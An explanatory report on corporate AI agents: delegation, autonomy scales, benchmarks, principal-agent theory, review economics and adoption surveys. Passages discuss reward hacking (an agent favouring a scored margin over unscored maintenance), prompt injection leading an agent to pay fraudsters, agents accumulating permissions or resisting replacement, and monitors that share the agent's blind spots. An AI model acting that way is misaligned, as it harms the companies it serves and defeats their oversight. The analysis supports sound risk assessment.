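# Corporate use of AI for strategy and for action in the world, and the safety of delegating to it

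## What changes when AI acts instead of answering

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to inform decisions and, increasingly, to carry them out. A board might ask an AI system whether to enter a new market, while the purchasing department gives another system a budget and lets it order supplies. The purchasing department is delegating, which means giving a system the right to decide or act on its behalf. Firms have always delegated to employees and contractors, and for decades they have let software run fixed procedures. The newer systems take an instruction in ordinary language, work out the steps and carry them out through the same email accounts, databases and payment systems that staff use.

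### From language model to agent

A large language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, and the training process adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve those predictions. Later stages use worked examples, ratings and automatic checks to make its answers more useful. A chatbot is a large language model that people use through a text box. It cannot look up today's price or send an email by itself, because it only produces text.

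But some of that text can be an instruction to other software. The model writes a line that names a tool, such as a supplier database, and gives the details of the request. A surrounding program reads the line, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then uses that result to write its next instruction. An AI agent is a system that repeats this process to pursue a goal over several steps, choosing actions, using tools and reacting to results.

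*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI developer Anthropic, gives an everyday example. An employee asks Anthropic's model, Claude, to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans the steps, extracts the amounts and vendors from the photographs, picks expense categories and files the claim. Then the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. Once it has permission, it reads the policy, revises the plan and carries on, without anyone having scripted these extra steps.

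Anthropic divides an AI agent into four parts: the model, the tools, the environment it runs in, and the "harness", meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model. A harness might require the agent to flag every expense over $100. A company that buys an agent usually has no say over the model but can largely control the other three parts. The environment affects safety because the same model poses different risks on a laptop inside the corporate network than on a private phone.

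Memory comes mostly from the surrounding program. A model does not carry the details of a task from one call to the next, so the program passes back the record of the work so far, and for longer jobs it stores notes that the agent can read later. If those notes contain a mistake, the agent can treat it as established fact days later. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and on what terms. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to run freely, to wait for a person's approval (an approval step) or not to run at all. For example, an agent may be free to read a calendar but need approval before it sends an invitation.

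### One purchase, two ways

Suppose a manager needs 2,000 shipping cartons by the end of the month. The manager could paste three quotes into a chatbot and ask which supplier to choose. The chatbot recommends the second. It may have missed a delivery charge or credited the supplier with a certificate it doesn't hold, but nothing happens until the manager places an order. With an agent, the manager types one sentence giving the quantity, the date and a $3,000 limit. The agent has access to a browser, an email account, the ordering system and a company card.

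| Step | Chatbot: who decides | Agent: who decides | What can go wrong | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the cartons | Manager | Manager; the agent fills any gaps | The agent assumes the wrong size or strength | Yes, freely, until the order goes out |
| Compare quotes | Manager, after reading the chatbot's ranking | Agent | The search misses a good supplier or a hidden fee | Yes; searching commits nobody |
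| Write to suppliers | Manager | Agent | The agent reveals the budget or promises repeat business | Partly; a correction does not unsend the first message |
| Order | Manager | Agent, unless an approval step intervenes | Wrong quantity, or the same order twice | Depends on the supplier's cancellation terms |
| Pay | Manager or accounts department | Agent, unless an approval step intervenes | The money goes to the wrong account or to a fraudster | Often slow and costly, sometimes impossible |

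In the chatbot version, an error has no effect until a person acts on it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, similarly notes that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. An agent's error can also persist through more steps before anyone notices it. A manager who pastes in quotes will probably notice if they are for the wrong size of carton, but an agent that assumed the wrong size at the start can carry that assumption through to payment, even if every later step follows correctly from it.

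Agents also give outsiders a new way to attack a company. The agent reads suppliers' web pages and emails, and any of these can contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material that the agent processes. A successful injection might cause an agent with a company card to make a payment, whereas a chatbot with no tools would give a bad recommendation. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks and monitors for them, but tells customers that its safeguards are no guarantee.

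Requiring a manager to approve an agent's payments helps, but if the manager approves a transfer to a fraudster, the money is no easier to get back. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. They rank what an agent can do on a five-step scale, from reasoning over supplied text to actions that are hard to undo. Drafts and pending records are on the fourth step, and payments and final submissions are on the fifth. A company can therefore require human approval for an irreversible action, or it can take that action away from the agent, for instance by having it draft an order that someone in purchasing sends.

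What triggers the pause also matters. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which stops the work at a fixed point every time, from an escalation, where the agent stops because it judges that it should not go on alone. Escalation spares the manager many interruptions, but it depends on the agent recognising that something is wrong. The carton order with the wrong size would go through, since nothing about it would look odd to the agent. For payments above some amount, a fixed checkpoint seems safer.

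### Advice, execution and open-ended objectives

An AI that buys cartons is carrying out a routine operation. Discussions of AI in business tend to treat this use and two others as the same, and the three go wrong in different ways.

One use of AI is advice on strategy. Strategic decisions, such as building a factory or buying a competitor, commit resources in ways that shape a company's long-term position and are hard to undo. An AI system that advises on them may have no tools beyond a search engine. People make the decisions, and they make few of them, so they have time to debate each one. The danger is poor advice that sounds convincing. It can take years to learn whether the advice was good, and even then nobody can see what the rejected option would have led to.

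Companies get feedback much sooner when AI carries out routine tasks than when it advises on strategy. They can see, for example, whether the cartons they ordered have arrived. The concern with routine tasks is that mistakes, excessive permissions and attacks will be repeated over thousands of transactions that no one person reads.

In the remaining use, a company gives an agent an open-ended objective, such as raising the packaging division's profit margin, and lets it choose how. The task has no list of steps and no natural end, and the instruction doesn't rule out most of what the company would object to. The agent could raise the margin by finding a cheaper supplier, but it could also mislead the current supplier about a rival bid or put off maintenance until next year.

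When a vendor calls a current product goal-directed, it may mean that the product can pursue a goal as broad as running a business, or something much more limited. Staufer and colleagues required agents in their index to be able to pursue high-level objectives, giving "make money" as an example. In practice, a product qualified if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and work from a high-level description of the task. That threshold is sensible for a catalogue, but it falls far short of running a business.

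A company can easily cross the boundaries without deciding to. If managers always accept the top-ranked supplier, advice has in effect become execution. If the carton agent gets a standing instruction to keep packaging costs down, it has an objective. A principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, needs different safeguards in each case, and a good record in one is weak evidence about another. For example, ten thousand correct orders are very little evidence that an agent can judge whether the company should buy its supplier.

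### Five levels of autonomy

How far an agent acts without a person's involvement is its autonomy. The most widely borrowed scale for it comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published. Graduated scales of automation are much older than language models: *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces the tradition to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. Feng and co-authors define each level by the role that remains for the user. Carried over to the carton purchase, the levels look like this:

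1. Operator. The manager runs the purchase and calls on the agent for pieces of it, such as a summary of a long quote.
2. Collaborator. Manager and agent share a plan and divide the work. The manager can edit anything the agent produces and take over any step.
3. Consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the manager for preferences and expertise, for example whether price matters more than delivery date. The manager can request changes but may have no means of taking over directly.
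4. Approver. The agent turns to the manager only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent.
5. Observer. The agent buys the cartons. The manager can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and that is all.

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is subtle, since both involve asking the manager. A level 3 agent asks what the manager wants from a supplier, while a level 4 agent picks a supplier and asks for a yes or no. At level 4, the manager therefore judges only one option and may never learn about the others.

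Feng and colleagues claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. To support this, they describe a workable agent at every level of autonomy, keeping the model, tools, environment and user's request (help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI) the same. A very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended if its job is narrow enough. A company that buys a better model is therefore not obliged to supervise it less. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same idea in a procedure where an assessment of the agent's capability informs, but does not settle, how much autonomy an organisation allows.

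Safin and Balta accept the five levels but object that a company cannot freely choose an agent's autonomy once the agent does real work. More autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct the agent, so they argue that the company must restrict it to actions the model can handle reliably alone. The test that Feng and co-authors propose also ties autonomy to capability. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help and rates it level 5 if it reaches a set success rate. Otherwise, the evaluator adds human involvement round by round until it does. The test therefore finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, and a better model will usually need less. A company is still free to grant an agent less autonomy than it could manage, but granting more leads to errors.

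Many companies would like to operate at Level 4 because it promises most of the labour saving while a person still approves the important steps. How well this works depends on how carefully that person reviews each request. Feng and colleagues warn of rubber stamping, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to approval prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. In one of its products, Anthropic addresses this by showing the user the whole plan beforehand to edit and approve once. This focuses the person's attention where judgement matters most, but the plan cannot take account of information that arrives after approval, such as a supplier's reply.

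Staufer and colleagues rated 30 products on the scale at the end of 2025, placing chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent required approval before sensitive operations such as checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser went ahead once a user had started it. On platforms where businesses build their own agents, people configure the agent by hand, at a low level of autonomy, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change with nobody present. HubSpot's Breeze, one of these platforms, requires approval for actions by default, but automatically triggered agents can run in the background without it. The person setting up the agent decides whether it needs approval, quite possibly without thinking of this as a design decision.

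### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents now handle much of the clerical work in the carton example. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model as able to fill out online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain from one model to the next, but Astra still fell short of the maximum score by more than a quarter, which is a lot for an unattended system with a payment card.

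Another common yardstick is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent will succeed with a given reliability. People often misread it. A 50% horizon of eight hours would mean that the agent fails half the time on tasks that take an expert a working day. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself can run. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, and its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

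The progress is uneven, which matters when comparing execution with strategy. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement. Its staff considered none of the new evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

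Results on ordinary office work are similar. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded their work by the standards it applies to its staff. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders, and none met the employee standard. One small research organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but they require an agent to gather context and use tools, as work in a large company would.

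Training is part of the explanation. Developers can reward a model automatically when a program runs or a calculation is correct, and models have improved fastest at coding and mathematics. This method is harder to apply to most strategic decisions, because their success is ill-defined and slow to confirm.

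## Theories of delegation and of how goals go wrong

Developers can train models more easily when results are easy to check, and the ease of checking may also determine which decisions companies hand over to AI. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the opening essay of a special issue of *Strategy Science*, builds a theory of delegation around this idea. It starts from the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles, which combines what a car can do with how much the driver leaves to it. For strategy, the essay separates the two, using one scale for the reasoning a question demands and another for the discretion a company grants.

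### Two ladders

The ladder of reasoning extends the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between noticing a pattern, predicting the effect of an action, and working out what would have happened if the action had been different.

| Level of reasoning | Typical question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | What will happen if this continues? | Adjusting stock or hiring to a sales forecast |
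| 2. Intervention | What happens if we do this? | Working out whether discount coupons cause extra purchases |
| 3. Extrapolation | What would happen if we did something new to us? | Apple reasoning from its success with phone chips to designing chips for laptops |
| 4. Building a new model | What would make this unprecedented future possible? | Sam Walton designing Walmart's network of stores to solve a supply problem |

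A company can easily mistake one level for another. In the coupon example, a delivery firm might send coupons to everybody because it sees that customers with coupons buy more. If the coupons change the behaviour of only some customers, the firm is giving money away to the rest. Data are also scarcer at higher levels. At level 4, the company has almost none until it launches the strategy, and collecting data that way is expensive.

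The ladder of delegation ranks the work given to AI by the seniority of the equivalent human job. As an analyst, AI gathers and summarises information. As an associate, it proposes options within a frame that people have set. As a unit manager, it makes recurring decisions, such as price changes, under budgets and rules. As a chief executive, it proposes or carries out major commitments, such as acquisitions. The five levels of autonomy instead describe how a person stays involved, so an agent that buys cartons with nobody watching has a great deal of autonomy but ranks low on the ladder.

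Csaszar and colleagues expect four conditions to govern how fast companies move up the tiers:

- Someone can score the decisions credibly and repeatedly.
- The company can bound the losses, or reverse course.
- It can state what a good result is without inviting the system to game the statement.
- It can audit the system and hold someone responsible for what it does.

The essay's central prediction is that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, even if other strategic questions demand deeper thought. A board needs a record of results before it can hand over a decision, however profound the system's reasoning sounds. A score also helps developers improve the system. Speech recognition and game-playing programs improved by optimising a score, often with methods unlike human reasoning. The essay's main precedent is share trading, where competition quickly led firms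 to hand decisions to algorithms once the algorithms did better than people on an accepted measure.

The essay acknowledges that trading is a favourable case, because strategic decisions are much harder to score. It offers a framework but no data on what companies have delegated, and it leaves open whether AI will need human-like causal reasoning to do strategy well. Its prediction about where companies will delegate is plausible, but it's a poor guide to where they should, because a company can measure the wrong thing precisely.

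It also suggests how AI could set strategy without anyone giving it a chief executive's authority. Price changes are frequent, easy to score and individually small, so they suit the unit-manager tier. But ten thousand price cuts amount to a decision to compete on price, and a competitor may respond accordingly. Csaszar and colleagues count pricing decisions as strategic once they determine a firm's competitive posture.

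Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, reached overlapping criteria from an engineering perspective. *Intelligent AI Delegation* includes verifiability and reversibility among the properties that should determine how a task is delegated. If a result is hard to check, the delegator needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. For high-consequence work, rigorous monitoring may cost so much that a human employee is cheaper.

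### An employee without a salary or a career

Economists study delegation as the principal–agent problem. A principal hires an agent who knows things the principal doesn't and may want different things. A purchasing manager, for example, may favour a supplier who takes her to football matches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the classic account, which Michael Jensen and William Meckling published in 1976. They divided the costs of the problem into three: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains because the agent still makes some decisions the principal would not have made.

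Companies limit these costs with pay tied to results, supervision and penalties. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) argues that all three work less well on AI. Bonuses and the threat of dismissal influence people who want or need money, but an AI agent has no concern for money or reputation unless someone builds it in. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that doing so could backfire because an agent that cared about its own resources would have the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control.

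*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) nonetheless proposes contracts under which an agent's tenure, memory and reputation depend on how it behaves. It sensibly suggests testing whether the agent's behaviour responds to the contract at all. But Oliver's objection seems to apply here too, since an agent that responds to the threat of losing its post has a reason to avoid being replaced.

Incentives may also address the wrong problem. When a human agent harms a principal, the cause is often disloyalty, but Kolt thinks that with AI it is often incompetence. A bonus would not stop an AI customer service agent from misstating the returns policy, because the error doesn't come from laziness or corruption. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies two reasons an agent's actions can diverge from the principal's goals even if the agent has no interests of its own. The principal cannot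 write down the whole objective, and the agent acts on information the principal never sees, such as a claim on a vendor's web page that an experienced buyer would dismiss.

If a company replaces a hundred buyers with a hundred copies of one AI agent, the copies are likely to misread the same instruction in the same way, while the buyers would mostly have misread different ones. The consultancy BCG warns that an agent could repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it, whereas colleagues can usually catch a person's mistake after a few repetitions.

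An agent's speed also makes it harder to supervise, and a person checking an agent that is better at the job may not recognise its errors. Companies can use other AI systems to monitor the agent, but Kolt points out that these monitors are prone to the same failings. A monitor built on the same model might well miss the same errors the agent does.

Agents can also delegate to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues use a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. Current models generally comply unless a request sets off a safety rule. In a chain of three agents, a slight misreading by the first can therefore reach the third without any agent flagging it.

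But in some respects software is easier to control than staff. Desai and Riedl (2026), a law professor and a computer scientist, argue that ordinary software engineering can constrain AI agents more strongly than the law constrains human ones. An employee can exceed a $3,000 spending limit and face the consequences later, while a payment system can block an AI agent's transfer. A company can also test an agent in the same situation a thousand times before deploying it. But someone has to think of each limit in advance, and a cap on payments does not prevent an agent from sending a misleading email to a supplier.

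In the law journal Jotwell, a reviewer of Kolt's article asks whether "loyalty" is the right word for software, or whether the problem is badly defined objectives and sloppy prompts. The second explanation seems to fit many business failures better.

### What the objective leaves out

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it the target. For example, when nobody is targeting the time a support desk takes to close a ticket, a short time usually means that staff solved the customer's problem quickly. But an agent told to resolve tickets quickly can achieve the same short time by closing them unresolved.

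Every business objective omits something. Kolt discusses an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are off limits, when to consult the owner or whether the AI agent may hire helpers. A human employee would fill many of these gaps from custom, law and concern for their job. A human agent also owes the principal a legal duty of loyalty, so the principal doesn't have to list every prohibition. Nobody has yet worked out how to write an equivalent duty into software.

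Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give the problem a mathematical form. They build on a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people with several duties shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. In the AI version, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, and its evaluators see only some of them. Let *w* be what a dimension is worth to the principal and *r* the reward that the evaluation attaches to it. The agent then behaves as if the dimension were worth:

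- λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation does not

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Whenever λ is above zero, the agent gives too little weight to the unmeasured dimensions, and the result is worth less to the principal than it could be.

A simple example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the packaging division cares equally about this year's margin and the upkeep of its machines, but scores the agent only on margin, with *r* equal to *w*, and that each result grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal is to split effort equally between the two. With λ at 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into margin, and the division loses about 5% of the possible value, which may be tolerable. With λ at 0.9, the agent follows its score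 almost exclusively. It puts 99% of its effort into margin, leaving almost none for upkeep, and the loss rises to about 23%.

According to the same paper, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools an agent has, the share of quality dimensions that evaluators cover eventually falls towards zero. Each tool adds something that can go wrong, and so may each pair of tools, for example when an agent feeds a figure from the wrong database into the payment system. Five tools make 10 pairs, and 20 tools make 190. But this share gives every dimension equal weight, and a company that checks payments and promises to customers may cover most of the possible damage with a few tests. The direction of the effect looks secure, but its size is uncertain. The theorem also assumes that the score pulls the agent away from the principal's aims, and the strength of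 that pull has to be measured for each model.

One reply is that language models understand what people mean, whereas the textbook failures come from much simpler systems, such as an agent that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up the research. The model refused on moral grounds. This result does make absurdly literal readings less likely, but it is weaker evidence about an agent forty steps into a task with a margin target to meet, which experiments on misconduct test directly. The harms that a business objective fails to rule out are also usually less obvious than giving people tumours. For example, human managers who understand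 their instructions still put off maintenance until the next year.

### Money, access and staying switched on

Goals can also go wrong when the stated objective is fine, because an agent may pursue instrumental subgoals that nobody asked for. Money, access to systems and continued operation, for example, help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such subgoals, whatever their final goals. This idea underlies much of the worry that advanced AI could seize power.

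The best-known mathematical support is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad examines in detail. They model an agent that moves between states, each of which carries a reward. They consider every way of rearranging these rewards among the states and find that moves that keep more options open tend to be best. Shutdown is a state that leads nowhere else, so avoiding it is the better move under most arrangements of the rewards.

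Thorstad doubts that much follows from this about real agents. Developers do not draw an agent's values at random from all possible shufflings, so a particular agent may not act as it would under most of them. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most agents would now choose to go there, although hardly anything of substance has changed. More broadly, he objects that something's usefulness is not enough to explain why an agent would pursue it. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things as well.

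Another philosopher, Tarsney (2025), takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim but thinks it may predict little, since it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's final goals. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but no purchasing agent has such a chance.

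The claim that matters to companies is much weaker than the one these philosophers dispute. Thorstad disputes the argument that AI will disempower humanity, but he grants that people pursue money in ordinary ways. An agent told to raise the packaging division's margin could likewise ask for a larger budget, request access to the production database in case it proves useful, or keep a login after the job that required it has ended. Department heads do similar things, and each step may be reasonable on its own, so the warning sign would be permissions that keep growing while the task stays the same. Experiments are needed to find out how far an agent would go to keep those permissions.

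### Whether language models have goals at all

Both accounts assume that an agent has a goal to pursue. Many writers object that language models have no stable goals. According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), the underlying model has no preferences or agenda of its own and plays whatever character the text calls for. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise notes that models learn from texts full of conflicting human aims and produce each answer partly by chance, guided by the conversation so far. *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds that a chatbot owns no property, supports no family and holds no office, so a goal it is given does not ordinarily become a lasting interest. Under this argument, persistent memory and a role in an organisation could change that.

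Even if the objection is right, a company can still come to harm, because harm requires only that the agent behave in a goal-directed way for the length of one task. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) distinguishes between holding the same preferences from task to task and persisting with one goal in spite of obstacles. An agent may be very persistent even if its preferences change between tasks, and persistence is what its buyers pay for. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* similarly concedes that an agent that can use email or a bank account can do real harm, such as tricking someone into sending money, even if it is only playing a part.

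There is some direct, small-scale evidence that language-model agents pursue goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent that had to find its way across a grid to a target. The agent did worse on harder grids, but its performance held up when a grid was altered without being made harder. The study also found a rough map of the agent's position and the target's inside the model, and the agent's moves broadly fitted that map. Crossing a grid is much simpler than running a business, but the agent was pursuing a goal in a fairly literal sense.

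Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same tasks at least 30 times each and split the errors into bias, where a model keeps failing in the same way, and variance, where it fails differently each time. Variance made up a larger share of the errors the longer the models reasoned or acted. The researchers therefore expect failures of capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, but newer agents stay on course for far longer.

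Critics also attacked their use of the word "incoherence" for the share of variance. In the discussion of a forum post, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, they pointed out that a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent by this measure. One of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety. Another defended the link between longer tasks and less consistent errors, which seems to be the well-supported part of the work.

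A company can detect inconsistent errors by running an agent twice and comparing the answers. This will expose an agent that picks a different wrong supplier on each attempt, but not one that always neglects maintenance because its objective omits it, since every run and every copy will repeat the error.

### What a review is worth

A person who checked each action would catch some failures of both kinds. Review is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is the error rate times the detection rate times the loss from an error.

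A retailer's agent might make 10,000 payments a month to suppliers and get 1% of them wrong. If a reviewer would notice 80% of the errors and an undetected error costs $200 on average, reviewing a payment is worth 1% × 80% × $200 = $1.60. At $40 an hour, that pays for 2 minutes and 24 seconds of a reviewer's time. Reviewing every payment at that pace would take 400 hours a month, the work of two or three full-time employees. The work would be tedious because 99 of every 100 payments would be correct, and if boredom cut the detection rate to 30%, a review would be worth only 60 cents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think a central question for anyone who delegates to AI is how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue.

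The agent might also, once in a million payments, accept forged bank details for a major supplier and send $5 million to a fraudster. This adds $5 to the expected loss on every payment, on top of the $2 from ordinary errors, so most of the expected loss now comes from an error the retailer has probably never seen. In a year of 120,000 payments, the error has about an 11% chance of happening at least once. In a month's trial of 10,000 payments, the chance is about 1%, so the trial will almost certainly make the agent look like a success.

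A longer trial gives only limited assurance. If the retailer sees no such fraud in 10,000 payments, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate assumed here. To lower that bound to one in a million, it would need about 3 million payments without an incident, which would take 25 years.

Human review is an uncertain remedy too, because its value depends on how many forgeries reviewers catch. If they caught 80%, a review would be worth $5.60 instead of $1.60. If they caught only 10%, because a good forgery looks like a routine change of bank details, it would be worth $2.10. Limiting the agent to sending $50,000 a day would be more effective. If someone discovers the fraud within the day, the rare error then adds 5 cents per payment instead of $5. In the terms of Csaszar and colleagues, the agent's decisions were easy to score from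 the start, but a good score could not make up for its unbounded losses.

The arithmetic treats each payment as independent of the others, which understates the risk. Copies of the agent that share a flaw can all fail at once, for example when a new tax rule takes effect or a supplier changes its invoice format. A trial month without such an event would not show how the agent handles one.

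## Surveys of how far large companies have gone

Companies seldom publish what they allow their AI agents to do, so most evidence of how far delegation has spread comes from surveys of managers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% in 2025. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

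### What "scaling" covers

McKinsey collected 1,719 responses online from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. It asked how far each respondent's organisation was using agents in each business function, and defined agents as systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow autonomously. An agent that orders and pays for cartons meets that definition, but so, probably, does one that fills in the order and leaves it for the purchasing department to send. The answers therefore show how widely organisations use agents, but not how much autonomy those agents have.

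Respondents could choose between no use, experimenting, piloting and scaling. The report does not define "scaling" by a number of users or transactions, and a respondent scaling agents in just one function counts towards the 40%. The shares within any single function are much smaller. Across companies of all sizes, 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The growth at large companies seems to have happened mostly in firms that already had agents, since the share experimenting fell from 25% to 16% while the share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%.

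The rise is probably real. With McKinsey's 595 respondents from large organisations, chance would move a 40% result by about four points either way. The bigger worry is that managers who are keen on AI may be more likely to answer. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which corrects for too many replies from one country but not for this. The sample also leans towards senior staff, since 1,078 of the 1,490 respondents who described their own use of AI at work were senior managers or higher.

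*The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a survey by the polling company Morning Consult, found a different pattern by company size. At companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees, 72% of respondents said that relevant teams used AI widely for general productivity work, compared with 48% at companies with 5,000 or more. Morning Consult questioned 3,003 American decision makers, all managers or above, on 21–24 July. It used three separate samples, with 2,003 people from businesses of any size and 500 from each of the two groups of larger companies.

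Morning Consult suggests that governance and compliance reviews are broader at the largest firms. Another possibility is that a manager in a company of 50,000 people sees less of what goes on there. The questions were about platforms, budgets and breadth of use, and the published results don't cover what agents may do without a person. The results show that large companies are buying AI (64% of the largest expect to spend more with their current suppliers), but not that they have delegated anything to it.

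### Why adoption rates run from 18% to 89%

In McKinsey's survey, 89% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Part of the difference is that the Census Bureau counts every firm once, whatever its size.

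*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares the Census survey with a survey of individual workers and a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The Atlanta survey weights each firm by its number of employees, which matters because firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of the jobs.

European statistical offices mostly leave out the smallest businesses. Among businesses with at least ten employees, Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts AI use at 20% in the EU in 2025, and the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) puts it at 35% in Britain in June 2026.

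| Survey | Who answers | What counts as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | Firms of all sizes, each counted once | The business used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 17–20% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025, in Allen | 5,000 to 6,000 individuals | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 41% of the workforce |
| Atlanta Fed executive survey, November 2025, in Allen | 1,032 responses, weighted by employees | The firm uses any of seven kinds of AI technology | 78% of the workforce is at such firms |
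| Eurostat, 2025 | EU businesses with 10 or more staff | The business uses AI technologies | 20% of businesses |
| ONS, June 2026 | UK businesses with 10 or more staff | The business uses at least one AI technology | 35% of businesses |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people, many of them senior | The organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 89% of respondents |

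Allen thinks that differences in which firms the surveys include, and how they weight them, probably explain most of the American gap. Newer Census figures suggest that these differences explain less. Weighting by employment raises the Census rate in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the Atlanta Fed's 78%. Even among firms with 250 or more employees, the Census Bureau found that only 37% used AI, so company size alone can't explain the gap.

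Wording must account for much of the rest. The Atlanta Fed's list of seven technologies includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, so a company can count as an AI user without having used a language model. The figure drops to 54% when only firms that generate text with language models are counted. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function. The reported rate among manufacturers rose from about 5% to about 12%, though their actual use is unlikely to have changed that much in a few weeks.

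Survey results also depend on who answers. About one in ten Census respondents say they do not know whether their firm uses AI, which is too few to explain the gap. Executives have a better overview, but Allen points out that they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. The official figures also have a low response rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) draws on answers from about 117,000 businesses, but only around 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau approached had replied.

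Official rates of AI use are higher for large companies. They are 37% in the United States and 49% in the UK for firms with at least 250 employees, and Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) reports 57.7% for large enterprises in 2025. American rates reach 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services. A more believable starting estimate than nine in ten is that a third to somewhat over half of large companies use AI at all, though the survey questions differ too much between countries to rank them.

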